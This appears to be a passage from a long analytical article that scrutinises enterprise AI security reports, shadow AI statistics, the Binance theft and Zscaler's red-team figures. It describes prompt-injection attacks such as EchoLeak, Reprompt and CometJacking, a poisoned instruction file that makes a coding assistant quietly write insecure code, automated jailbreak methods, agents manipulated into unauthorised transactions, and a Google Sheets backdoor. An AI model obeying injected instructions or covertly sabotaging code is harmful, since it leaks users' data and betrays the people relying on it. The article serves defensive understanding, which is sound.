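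A company can also give its staff an approved AI tool in a private environment, which makes them much less tempted to use something else. Zscaler says this keeps the company's data away from the AI vendor. The 2025 edition, which used the example of ChatGPT on a Microsoft server, made it clearer that this depends partly on contracts with Microsoft and OpenAI. A private tool also collects sensitive prompts in one place, and Zscaler predicts that ransomware groups and governments will attack such data stores.

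A company can't review or restrict an AI tool it doesn't know about, so an inventory is useful even though it doesn't stop data from leaving. Making one should be manageable for most companies if they use about ten AI applications a month, the average Check Point found.

Least privilege, the part of zero trust that gives each person or program only the access it needs, limits the damage when other defenses fail. Check Point Research describes a test in which an approved connection between ChatGPT and Google Drive retrieved more than 400 sensitive files in under a second, in response to one ordinary question. Tighter permissions would have helped, whereas a chatbot blocklist wouldn't have, because the company had approved the connection. But somebody has to go through years of shared folders and decide who needs access to what. Least privilege also doesn't prevent leaks by people who need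 the data for their jobs, such as the finance director with the memo.

Independent evidence that these controls reduce leaks is thin. Check Point Research found that the share of prompts containing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% between October 2025 and May 2026, and that 87–93% of organisations had at least one such prompt every month. But Check Point also sells security products, and it didn't compare companies with and without particular controls. It concludes that technical controls are important because Europe had the highest rate of risky prompts despite its strict privacy laws, but the high rate is at most evidence about how well those laws work.

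Comparing Check Point's figures with the recomputed block rates doesn't settle whether blocking reduces the sensitive data that reaches AI tools, either. Zscaler's financial customers block the most, and Check Point found that 2.72% of prompts at financial companies were risky, compared with 3.45% overall. But Check Point's lowest rate, 0.65%, was for information technology companies, and Zscaler's technology customers block relatively little. Zscaler and Check Point also have different customers and define industries differently. A better test would be to switch on a filter for a random half of a company's departments, then compare how much sensitive data reaches AI tools from each half by any route, including personal accounts.

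Guidance from public bodies is more general. Zscaler points to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Organisations that follow it keep an inventory of their AI systems, assign responsibility for them, and measure and manage their risks. The framework doesn't cover whether to block a particular application such as Grammarly. Zscaler advertises that its product maps security controls to the framework, which may save a customer some paperwork but doesn't show that the controls prevent leaks.

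## AI used without approval, and AI inside approved software

Zscaler's report doesn't count shadow AI, meaning AI used without approval, although ITPro announced its "rise" in a February subheading. Zscaler tells executives that approved AI is the larger risk, but doesn't publish a count for that either. The two are also hard to separate. In one set of browser data, nearly half of AI conversations at work ran through employees' personal accounts, including on tools that many employers approve.

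### What a proxy can recognise

Suppose an accountancy firm buys ChatGPT business accounts and bans all other chatbots, but one accountant uses DeepSeek anyway. The firm's proxy can usually recognise this from the domain name alone, though it might miss a chatbot so new that nobody has categorised it yet.

An employee might use ChatGPT, which the firm allows, but log in with a personal account. Personal and company accounts connect to the same domain, so the proxy has to decrypt the request and find something that identifies the account. An email address may not be enough, because people can open a free account with their work address.

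Then the maker of the firm's email software adds a button that summarises long threads. The request for a summary goes to the same company as the rest of the email traffic. A proxy that decrypts the request may be able to recognise the feature by its full web address. But if the email company's servers write the summaries before anyone asks for them, the proxy has no separate request to recognise. The firm approved the email software, but it may well never have decided whether to allow the button.

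When a partner drafts a client letter using the firm's approved ChatGPT account, the proxy can log the use and a data loss prevention (DLP) filter can check the letter. The client's details still leave the firm, even though nobody has broken a rule.

### Approved where, and by whom?

Zscaler bases its warning about approved AI on the claim that "mainstream, sanctioned AI tools" account for most AI activity. That may be true, but the published figures rank applications by traffic and don't separate customers that approved an application from those that didn't. Some companies may approve ChatGPT while others forbid it. Zscaler treats ChatGPT as a mainstream tool in the traffic figures, but later in the report lists it with Grok and DeepSeek as a public tool through which shadow AI exposes data.

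The block rate doesn't measure the amount of shadow AI, because unapproved use that succeeds is counted among the allowed requests, along with approved use. A blocked request shows that a person or a background program tried to reach a forbidden service. A tool's popularity is also a poor guide to whether companies approve it, since customers blocked over half of Grammarly's requests.

To show that requests to unapproved applications rose, Zscaler would need two counts a year apart, which it could probably get from its logs. ITPro's subheading seems to be based on Desai's interview remarks, which are a reasonable opinion but not a measurement.

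### Personal accounts in the browser data

Akamai has better data on accounts because it bought LayerX, whose software monitors AI use in employees' browsers and detects which identity they use. LayerX found that 47.11% of AI conversations at its customers used personal identities and the rest used corporate ones. Of the corporate conversations, 14.4% ran on a personal licence, typically a free account opened with a work email address.

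Together these figures mean that about 45% of conversations had both a corporate identity and a business licence. The other 55% were at least partly outside the employer's control. (Akamai's text can also be read as saying that the 14.4% is a share of all conversations, which would lower the 45% to about 38%. But its chart divides only the corporate ones.)

People used personal accounts for more than 60% of conversations with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the standard version of Copilot. They used them for 9.45% of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy with their office software, and 1.85% of those with Gemini Enterprise.

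The ChatGPT figure complicates Zscaler's argument. If Zscaler's customers resemble LayerX's, most ChatGPT conversations at those companies run through accounts the employer doesn't manage, even where the employer has approved ChatGPT. So most AI activity could easily be in approved tools without most of it being in approved accounts. A company's contract with OpenAI may well not cover most of what staff type into ChatGPT, though an executive who read only that approved AI is the main risk might conclude that it does.

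But 47% probably isn't the share of AI work that breaks a rule. Planning a holiday with a personal account counts the same as pasting a client's tax return into one, and some employers may allow staff to use their own accounts. Akamai also doesn't say how many companies or users it studied, and its sample consists of companies that bought a product for controlling browser activity. On the other hand, browser data leaves out phones, where personal accounts are presumably even more common.

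AI companies may use data from the free accounts to train public models, depending on each provider's terms and each user's settings. Those can't be inferred from the type of licence, so Akamai goes too far when it writes that the companies were doing this. The employer's main problem is that it can't check the settings or make the provider delete anything.

The top 5% of users were at least 12 times as active as anyone in the less active half. Akamai concludes that these "power users" generate the majority of AI interactions, but the published numbers show only that they generate at least a fifth. That minimum comes from an average of 36 conversations per user and at least 144 for each user in the top 5%. The true share could be far higher. Akamai also doesn't report whether heavy users rely on personal accounts more than other people do, which would help an employer decide whom to talk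 to first.

Applications follow a similar pattern. On average, more than 20% of staff used each of the four most popular AI applications. Below tenth place, the share was under 5%, and by thirtieth place it was close to zero. Most of the thousands of applications in Zscaler's count must therefore have very few users at any one company, which makes them easy to overlook but limits how much data each one can receive.

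Browser extensions are harder to judge by their user numbers. About 10% to 18% of users had at least one AI extension, depending on company size, and 73% of the AI extensions asked for permissions that Akamai rates as high or critical. About 42% asked to run scripts, compared with 15% of all extensions. A writing assistant needs to read the page to work, so these permissions aren't a sign of bad intent. But an extension with wide permissions can also read a customer database open in another tab, and the proxy can inspect only what the extension sends out. About 16% of AI extensions also had known vulnerabilities, compared with 11% of all extensions.

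### Shadow AI in 43% of incidents

None of this measures how often shadow AI causes harm. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, produce the most cited evidence on that, an annual study of companies that have had a data breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the latest sample as 602 organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, their breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, and shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents. Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, gives the previous year's figure as 20%.

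Callahan treats the 43% as a share of all breaches, while Cybersecurity Dive refers to incidents. The difference could be large, because companies often count any policy violation as an "incident", including an employee using a chatbot without permission.

A bigger limitation is that every organisation in the study had a breach. If 43% of companies *without* a breach also had comparable problems with shadow AI, IBM's figure would be no evidence that shadow AI makes a breach more likely. That isn't far-fetched, given how common personal accounts are in the LayerX data. Even in a breach "involving" shadow AI, the attacker may have got in another way.

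The doubling is still striking, and weaker rules don't seem to explain it. More than two-thirds of organisations had no process for limiting shadow AI, only slightly more than in 2025. Staff may have used more AI, and investigators may also have started asking about it after a year of heavy discussion in the industry.

Claims about cost need similar care. VentureBeat (2025) reported that breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, citing the previous edition, which was based on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations. It called the shadow AI figure nearly 16% more than the overall average of $4.44 million, but the difference is about 4%. The article also describes shadow AI as a "$670,000 problem". That number probably compares companies with a lot of shadow AI to those with little or none. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For example, a company that doesn't know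 which chatbots its staff use may not know which of its servers need updating.

IBM (2026) also found that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Some of those systems were presumably approved, so the study doesn't support treating shadow AI as the whole problem. It also doesn't show whether shadow AI or approved AI is the greater risk, because the 57% of incidents without shadow AI include all those that didn't involve AI.

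Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in November 2025 that more than 40% of organisations would have a security or compliance incident linked to unauthorised AI by 2030. Gartner's forecast covers organisations in general, while IBM's 43% refers to incidents at organisations that had a breach, so IBM's figure doesn't show that the forecast has already come true.

### The CISA uploads

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive government documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Akamai's account of the case, which doesn't name the official, describes the documents as unclassified but intended for internal use. It stresses that a highly trained person uploaded them during routine work, with no attack or break-in.

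The case doesn't fit the definition of shadow AI well, though people often cite it as an example. According to Politico, Gottumukkala had obtained special permission to use ChatGPT when most staff couldn't. The problem was the documents he uploaded. A list of banned applications would have made no difference, because he was exempt from it. A DLP filter might have stopped the uploads if it could recognise the documents. An approved account in a private environment would have helped most, since he could have had his summaries without sending the documents to a public service.

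### Four risks of embedded AI

Zscaler calls embedded AI one of the "fastest growing and least visible" sources of AI risk, but has no growth figure to support this. It would struggle to produce one, because it defines embedded AI as AI features inside software that it doesn't classify as generative AI. Its explanation of the risks is more useful and doesn't depend on the traffic counts.

The most mundane risk is inherited permissions. Years ago, someone at the accountancy firm saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that all staff can open, and nobody noticed because nobody looked there. Then the firm switches on an AI assistant that can search everything its user has permission to open. When a trainee asks what managers earn, the assistant finds the spreadsheet within seconds. The assistant has not broken any access rule. A proxy is also unlikely to block the request, because an employee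 is using approved software to read a file they are allowed to read. The remedy is to restrict who can open the folder.

Embedded AI also reads emails, support tickets and attachments from people outside the company, any of which can contain a prompt injection. Zscaler gives two examples from Microsoft's Copilot products. In one, EchoLeak, an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to someone whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background, follow the instructions and pass company data to the attacker through a web address. Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the details came out in June 2025. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

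Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, required the victim to click a link. The link opened Copilot with a prompt written by the attacker, which Copilot ran with the victim's account. Varonis, another security company, published the method in January 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Reprompt worked on the consumer version of Copilot but not on Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it is an odd example of a risk from enterprise software. Zscaler labels both examples "real-world", which is fair in that the flaws existed in real products, but researchers found them and neither has a known victim.

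Microsoft could fix these two flaws without its customers doing anything. Prompt injection in general is harder to prevent, and it also affects other companies' products. Akamai describes CometJacking, in which LayerX's researchers put instructions for Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, into a link. The researchers also showed that someone who edits a project's instruction file can make an AI coding assistant produce insecure code while the assistant appears to work normally.

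An AI feature often depends on an outside model, a search component that fetches documents, and connectors to other software. A thief has to compromise only one of these parts, so the accountancy firm has to trust them all. The firm might review and approve its email assistant in March, but if the maker switched to another model provider or added a connector to the firm's cloud storage in June, the review would no longer describe the product.

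LayerX's example is an attack it calls CursorJacking, which targets the AI coding assistant Cursor. Akamai's text describes a rogue browser extension, but its diagram shows an add-on inside Cursor itself. The attack doesn't need prompt injection. The add-on reads a local database where Cursor keeps its access keys, including keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and sends the keys to the attacker. The attacker can then use those services at the developer's expense and perhaps reach the developer's code.

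The damage is worse when the AI can act. If the email assistant misreads a forged invoice and writes a bad summary, an employee may still notice. If it can also update the supplier's bank details, the next payment goes to the thief. Zscaler adds that AI output can influence decisions in ways that are hard to audit, even if the AI takes no action itself. This seems right, since an employee who approves a payment based on a summary may leave no record that they relied on it. A company can require a person to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, though this uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

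### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them do it. Binance's first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI. A longer report on 3 November mentioned the AI tool.

The fullest summary of that report is EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). In June, an engineer searching online for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but by then the attackers had information about the engineer and colleagues.

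In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine job platform. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment to a work computer. Malicious code in the assignment ran during setup without triggering the computer's defences. On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers on the wallet team. On one device, they found a digital credential, called a token, that let its holder put new programs on Binance's servers.

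Nine days later, the attackers used that access to reach the service that signs withdrawals. Five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys, and the attackers didn't need the keys if they could get Binance's own service to sign. The company promised to cover the losses and rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tools.

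The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation" (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026).

People disagreed immediately about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI is "making hacking so much easier now", in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from loose instructions. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, took nearly the opposite view from Zhao in The Jerusalem Post's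 *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said the new thing was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". He also said "None of it required a model" about the other steps, including the fake recruiter and the malicious file.

The vibe-coding explanation is the weakest. An engineer wanted an AI coding product, but the harmful download was a fake copy of an ordinary installer, and an advertisement for any popular program could have lured the engineer. Binance also replaced that computer months before the theft. The attackers still knew from June whom to approach.

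Zhao may be right about hacking in general. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) cites researchers who told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques point to wider use of AI, possibly including the choice of targets. Landymore suggests that AI may also have generated the fake recruiter's photos and videos, but this is a guess. Blaming the attackers' AI is also convenient for the founder, because it draws attention away from the company credential stored on an engineer's device.

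Segal's account fits the published facts best, although he also sells a product, a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls. He points out that the other steps didn't *require* a model, but the attackers may still have used one. It also isn't clear what the internal AI tool did. The attackers may have tricked it with a prompt injection, or just used the access it gave to the engineer whose computer they controlled. A prompt injection would exploit a weakness specific to AI. But if they only used the engineer's access, any internal tool with the same permissions might have worked just as well, and the remedy would be ordinary least privilege. Either way, the token's broad permissions look at least as important as the AI, because without them the attackers would have reached two more laptops but been unable to sign a withdrawal.

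The tool was Binance's own, so a ban on shadow AI wouldn't have removed it. Though only a single case, it illustrates Zscaler's warning about approved AI much better than anything in Zscaler's traffic data. Segal advised running unknown code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also suggested that companies promise not to punish staff who report a mistake made while job hunting, since otherwise they have a good reason to keep quiet. An accountant who has pasted a client's file into a forbidden chatbot has the same reason.

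## How quickly AI systems failed Zscaler's tests

Zscaler's best-known evidence that approved AI systems are easy to attack is a red-team study in which software made about 222,000 hostile attempts on systems at more than 25 companies. Every system failed at least once, and the median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes. But a chatbot could fail a test by straying off topic, and faster testing would have produced a shorter time. In August 2026 Zscaler used the 16-minute figure again, as if it were how long a complete break-in takes.

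### Who ran the tests

Software probably did most of the testing, though Zscaler credits the results to its "red teaming experts." On 3 November 2025, Zscaler (2025) announced that it had bought SPLX, which makes automated tools for attacking AI systems. In the same announcement, Zscaler advertised more than 5,000 ready-made attack simulations. The AI security report came out 85 days later.

The case study doesn't name SPLX, but its tests closely match those on SPLX's platform. The four main groups of tests have the same names as those in the platform's manual, which Zscaler now publishes. Several of the attack strategies also appear in *Test Case Parametrization*, part of SplxAI's older documentation for the platform. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists bias, off-topic conversations and intentional misuse among the problems the platform detects, and all three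 are in Zscaler's top ten. Zscaler's later article *The Next Advancement with OpenAI* describes the company's AI red teaming as "formerly SPLX".

Zscaler gives no dates for the tests. Some probably took place at SPLX's customers before the purchase, so the 25 companies may have little overlap with the 9,000 organisations in the traffic data.

Suppose an insurer wants to test the chatbot on its website. An employee connects the chatbot to the platform, describes its purpose and chooses some "probes", which are sets of attacks that each target one kind of weakness. A language model then writes the attacks. An attack may be a single message or a conversation that starts with harmless questions and turns hostile later. The software can also disguise an attack, for example by translating it or putting it in a picture.

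The software records each attempt as "passed" if the attack didn't work, "failed" if it did, or "error". SplxAI explains in a July 2025 manual that "error" means something went wrong in communicating with the chatbot. Such errors are presumably why Zscaler reports 222,000 attacks, of which about 199,000 "completed successfully without error". Those 199,000 attempts got a usable answer, but the AI system resisted many of them.

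The software also classifies each answer as a pass or a failure. Zscaler doesn't say how often the software makes mistakes, or whether a person checked a sample. Even if it misjudged only one answer in 1,000, it would record about eight false failures per company, so a chatbot that never failed would still look vulnerable.

The sample is also hard to interpret. According to Zscaler's manual, customers can test systems in development as well as live ones, and they can connect the platform directly to a language model with no application around it. If the insurer tests a half-finished chatbot to fix it before launch, its failures are weak evidence of how the finished version will perform. But companies that pay for red teaming probably take security more seriously than most, so an average company's systems could be less secure.

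### What counted as a failure

Zscaler ranks its test categories by failure rate, which is presumably the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Test category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Bias | 49% |
| Off-topic answers | 47% |
| Manipulation | 45% |
| Competitor check | 45% |
| Intentional misuse | 44% |
| Question answering | 44% |
| Web address check | 43% |
| Web address check, single attempt | 36% |
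| Privacy violation | 33% |
| Phishing | 30% |

The insurer's chatbot has gone off topic if someone gets it to write a pasta recipe, and it has probably failed the competitor check if it says that a rival sells cheaper travel cover. Both may annoy the insurer, but neither gives an attacker access to anything. Bias can do more harm, for example if the chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names, but it doesn't let an attacker into the company's systems either.

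Manipulation is closer to a security problem. If a user can persuade the chatbot to ignore its instructions, someone could try the same thing after the insurer lets the chatbot change policies or issue refunds.

Privacy violations and phishing are the most obviously dangerous categories, and they rank last in the top ten. A 33% failure rate for privacy is still alarming if the systems had access to real customer records, but a chatbot that can read only an insurer's public brochures has none to leak. Zscaler doesn't say whether the systems it tested had such access, or what they revealed.

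Zscaler never defines "critical" in the study, so readers can't tell from the word how serious the failures were. On the platform, every probe has a risk priority of low, medium, high or critical. The default priority depends on whether the AI system is public or internal and whether it retrieves documents, and SplxAI let customers change it. If Zscaler used these labels, it rated each failure by the probe that found it, regardless of what the chatbot revealed. The same answer could then be critical at one company and medium at another.

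Zscaler also groups the failures into five broader areas. It counts "64 pairs (67.3684%)" for security, 61 pairs for safety, 57 for business alignment, 40 for hallucination and trustworthiness, and 18 for customers' own tests. The percentages are all shares of 95 pairs, but Zscaler doesn't explain what a pair is. They add up to far more than 100%, so one pair can have failures in several areas.

Each pair may be a company and one of its AI systems, which would mean about four systems per company. If that guess is right, 31 of the 95 systems had no recorded security failure. Zscaler says that every system had at least one critical vulnerability, so those 31 would have had theirs in areas such as safety or business alignment. "Critical" would then cover quite a lot besides security.

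Zscaler describes its result in stronger terms in the report's key findings and the press release than in the case study. The case study gives 16 minutes as the median time to the "first critical failure". The key findings say most enterprise AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". The press release says "compromised" and, in a heading, calls all the systems "Vulnerable to Breach at Machine Speed". The release does mention "controlled scans", but a reader would reasonably expect a breach to involve stolen data or an intruder in the system. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, could have led to that kind of breach, whereas a pasta recipe could not.

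### Why every system failed

Zscaler concludes from the 100% failure rate that "no AI system is safe by default". That may well be right, but with this many attempts, a system would have to be almost perfect to avoid failing once.

Dividing 222,000 attempts among 25 companies gives about 8,900 each. Suppose every attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a critical failure, and the attempts are independent of each other. The chance that one attempt causes no failure is 0.999, so the chance of getting through all 8,900 is 0.999 multiplied by itself 8,900 times:

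1 − 0.999^8,900 ≈ 99.99%

That is the chance that a given company has at least one failure. The chance that all 25 companies do is about 99.7%. Counting only the 199,000 completed attempts barely changes the result.

If the 95 pairs are separate systems, each faced only about 2,300 attempts. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each attempt would then leave roughly a tenth of them without a failure, but with a 1 in 200 chance, it would be more than 99% likely that all 95 failed at least once.

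The attempts weren't really independent, since many were variations on the same idea. A chatbot that refuses a request in English will often refuse a translation of it. In an extreme case, if the 8,900 attempts at a company were only 100 different attacks, and every copy of an attack had the same result, a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once. So the calculation shows that we can't tell from the 100% figure whether a system fails once in 1,000 attempts or every other time, not that the systems were nearly safe.

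The failure rates by category are more informative, and they are bad. Still, how much a single failure matters depends on what the system can do. The insurer can tolerate a chatbot that recommends a competitor once in 1,000 hostile conversations, but not an agent that hands over the customer database at that rate, because an attacker can also automate the attempts and needs only one success.

### What the 16 minutes depends on

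The time to the first failure depends on how fast the tester sends requests. The platform has settings for the maximum number of requests per minute and for sending several at once. If the insurer's chatbot fails on the 160th attempt, that takes 16 minutes at ten attempts a minute but less than three minutes at 60. The insurer could make its result look better by choosing a slower setting, without making the chatbot safer.

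The order of the tests also affects how quickly a system fails, because the platform runs its probes one after another. A chatbot that is weak only against the last probe could take hours to fail.

Zscaler doesn't publish the pace, so the 16 minutes can't be converted into a failure rate. For a constant chance *p* of a critical failure on each attempt, the median number of attempts *m* is where (1 − *p*)^*m* equals one half. This gives very different answers for different speeds:

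| Attempts per minute | Attempts in 16 minutes | Implied chance of a critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | 160 | 1 in 231 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 1 in 2,309 |

Unless the tests were extremely slow, these chances are far below the 30–49% in Zscaler's table of categories. At a failure rate of one in three, more than half of the systems would have failed by their second attempt. The most likely explanation is that most failures in the table weren't critical. That would count in Zscaler's favour, because the 16 minutes probably wouldn't then be just the time to the first off-topic answer. But the critical tests may also have run late in the sequence, and Zscaler doesn't say which categories the critical failures came from.

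In Zscaler's tests, the median time to first failure was 16 minutes, and 90% of first failures came within 87 minutes. If every system had faced the same constant risk, 90% would have come within about 53 minutes, so either the systems or the tests clearly differed. The fastest failure took one second, so it must have come on one of the first prompts.

Zscaler also reports that in 72% of companies, "the very first test executed" found a critical vulnerability. This can't mean the first prompt, because the median time would then have been a few seconds. On the platform, a "test run" is a group of probes that can involve many prompts, so the 72% probably refers to the first run. If so, the first run found no critical vulnerability in 28% of companies, which Zscaler doesn't mention when it writes that most organisations "fail immediately".

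### "Simplicity wins"

Zscaler compares eight attack strategies and concludes that the simplest work best. Single-message attacks, which it calls "one-shot", succeeded 60% of the time. The lowest success rate among the eight strategies was 10%.

The chart lists the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight strategies. Together, those samples would total more than a million attempts, over five times as many as Zscaler completed. Zscaler also writes that one-shot attacks had the largest sample, which can't be true if all eight are equal.

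The figure 135,443 seems likely to be the total for all the strategies, though Zscaler doesn't say so. It could instead be the number of one-shot attacks, copied to the other rows by mistake, but that seems less likely. The overall failure rate would then be at least 44%, even if all the remaining attempts used the least successful strategy. Only six categories in the top ten reach 44%, so nearly all the attempts would have to be in those six.

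A bigger problem with the comparison is that "one-shot with retry" succeeded only 25% of the time, although retrying should never make an attack less likely to work. Zscaler may have counted each retry as a separate attempt, which would lower the rate. It may also have used the strategies for different purposes, perhaps single messages for off-topic answers and longer conversations for secrets. Either way, the chart doesn't show that a simple attack beats an elaborate one at the same task.

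The chart of disguises is also hard to use. Some of its rates could be based on as few as 50 attempts, and "Multilanguage" appears four times with no explanation of how the entries differ. Zscaler's more general point, that a system may refuse a request in one form and accept it in another, doesn't depend on the ranking.

### Counting harmful actions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a 2025 public competition that used a stricter measure than Zscaler did. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it made the agent violate a policy, for example by giving unauthorised access to data or carrying out an illicit financial transaction. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

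That is a success rate of about 3%, roughly a tenth of the rates in Zscaler's top ten. The rates aren't directly comparable, since people in a competition try many ideas that don't work and the agents differed from Zscaler's chatbots. Even at 3.3% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When Zou and colleagues later tested a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models, nearly all the agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts.

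So Zscaler's broad conclusion, that a persistent attacker will usually get something out of an AI system, holds even when the failures are harmful actions. The number of attempts is a more useful measure than minutes because it doesn't depend on how fast the tester works. The insurer could use it to compare two versions of its chatbot.

### The frontier-AI study of summer 2026

On 24 July 2026, *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) reported a test that looked much more dramatic. Zscaler had spent 90 days using frontier models (the most capable available) from Anthropic and OpenAI to assess "dozens of real enterprise environments". The median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes, and 90% of environments were "compromised in under 90 minutes".

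Two weeks later, Zscaler described the work differently. Its *Frontier AI Readiness Report* (2026) says "we didn't apply Frontier AI to organizations' environments". Zscaler had tested the models on its own infrastructure and used what it learned to design an assessment for other companies. The accompanying blog post, *ThreatLabz 2026 Report*, adds that Zscaler imitated AI attacks in isolated simulations. The post opens with a minute-by-minute account of a break-in, which Zscaler says is hypothetical.

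Zscaler scanned the companies' systems that were reachable from the internet, reviewed security settings and used traffic records where it could. It then gave each company a score out of 100. Hiding systems from attackers and limiting how far an intruder can spread were worth 25 points each, governing AI and protecting data were worth 20 each, and decoys were worth 10. Scores ranged from 17 to 60, with an average of 37.

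Underhill was partly right about the models, because a frontier model did help to assess the companies, though it didn't attack them. Zscaler describes an "Opus engine", apparently based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the scan results, removed 84% of the candidate problems on average and looked for ways to combine the rest. This is hard to reconcile with Zscaler's assurance in the blog post that it didn't use the models "directly on any live enterprise data other than our own".

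The 16 minutes is almost certainly the old figure from January. In the readiness report, Zscaler describes a seven-step attack that starts with an exposed VPN appliance, the device staff use to connect to the company network from outside, and ends with stolen data. Below it, after the words "Total time from initial scan to exfiltration", Zscaler writes that "enterprise AI systems" reached a median time to first critical failure of 16 minutes. This matches the January measurement almost word for word. The January press release also gives another figure Underhill reported, 90% in under 90 minutes. Zscaler describes no new sample or timing.

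The January tests didn't involve breaking into a VPN appliance, stealing a password or moving through a network, so they can't show how long any of that takes. The subheading of Underhill's article also changes the meaning by saying that frontier AI exploited weaknesses "in as little as 16 minutes". The 16 minutes was a median, and the fastest failure in January took one second.

Zscaler says it validated the seven-step sequence "across assessed environments", but its explanation supports only the weaker claim that every "component was observed in organizations' environments". One company may have had the exposed VPN appliance and another the overly broad access rules. Zscaler also says a company's security team would see no alert during the attack, but the assessment didn't cover incident response or security software on individual computers, or test the rules that security teams use to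 detect intrusions.

Even the number of companies is uncertain. Underhill wrote "dozens", and Zscaler wrote "hundreds" in August. All twelve of Zscaler's industry shares fit a group of 38, in which one company is 3%, two are 5%, three are 8%, four are 11%, five are 13% and six are 16%. Four of the twelve shares are 8%. (The shares add up to 39 companies, so one company may count towards two industries.) This pattern would be unlikely with hundreds of companies. Zscaler may have assessed hundreds by August but calculated the percentages from the first few dozen.

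Zscaler reports that every company lacked identity-based authentication for its AI, meaning a check on who is using it. But its examples include public chatbots that don't require a login, and the insurer wants strangers to use the chatbot on its website. An internal AI system that anyone on the internet can query is a much worse problem. Zscaler found some serious cases, including exposed gateways to AI models, but doesn't say how many companies had them.

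The more ordinary findings are probably the most useful. About nine in ten companies had exposed VPN appliances, and more than a third had internet-facing systems with flaws that criminals were already exploiting. The average company decrypted and inspected only about 36% of its encrypted traffic. If Zscaler's customers in the January report were similar, their filters could have missed a lot of sensitive data sent to AI tools.

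Other companies have confirmed parts of what Zscaler says about frontier models. Cloudflare found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit, whereas earlier models tended to stop after describing a bug. The security startup XBOW called Mythos "extremely powerful for source code audits", according to Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But XBOW found the model weaker at confirming that an exploit works, and said it sometimes overstated how much a finding mattered. The security companies in Axios's article got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models. That was in May, and newer models may need less help.

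Zscaler describes a similar experience in *When the Scanner Starts Thinking*. Models exaggerated the severity of problems when they had too little information about the system. When shown examples of earlier findings, they looked for more of the same and stopped searching for anything new.

Desai said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are Collapsing The Exploit Window, Zscaler Warns* that the models could chain minor flaws together "in minutes versus days". Zscaler's benchmark results were much more modest, with twice as many serious findings as older tools and conventional testing in half the time. Both could be true if chaining speeds up the most, but Zscaler hasn't published timings for it.

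## Malware written with AI: the cases and how it is recognised

Zscaler describes two campaigns in which attackers seem to have used AI to help write malware. Its evidence is mostly the style of the code, such as emojis in error messages, which is a useful clue but not proof. Google and Sophos have documented other cases better, and those cases leave little doubt that attackers use AI this way. There is much less evidence that AI has made malware more powerful.

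### The spreadsheet backdoor

*APT Attacks Target Indian Government Using SHEETCREEP, FIREPOWER, and MAILCREEP* (Chang and Singh, 2026) describes a campaign that Zscaler calls "Sheet Attack". An official receives a PDF with a blurred document and a button to download the full text. The button leads to the attackers' website, which sends malicious files only to Windows computers in India. Opening the files installs SHEETCREEP, a backdoor (a program that lets an attacker operate the computer remotely).

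The SHEETCREEP backdoor uses Google Sheets for command and control, the channel through which it receives commands and sends back results. Each infected computer has its own sheet, where the attacker enters commands in one column. The backdoor checks the sheet every three seconds, carries out any new command and writes the result in a second column.

Security software often recognises malware by the unfamiliar server it contacts. Here the official's computer contacts Google, as it may do all day for ordinary work. Google won't be on a list of dangerous websites, and a ministry that uses Google Sheets can't simply block it. Even a proxy that decrypts the traffic can't read the commands, because SHEETCREEP encrypts them separately. The requests themselves are more suspicious, because a computer left on all day would check the sheet 28,800 times, and not from a browser.

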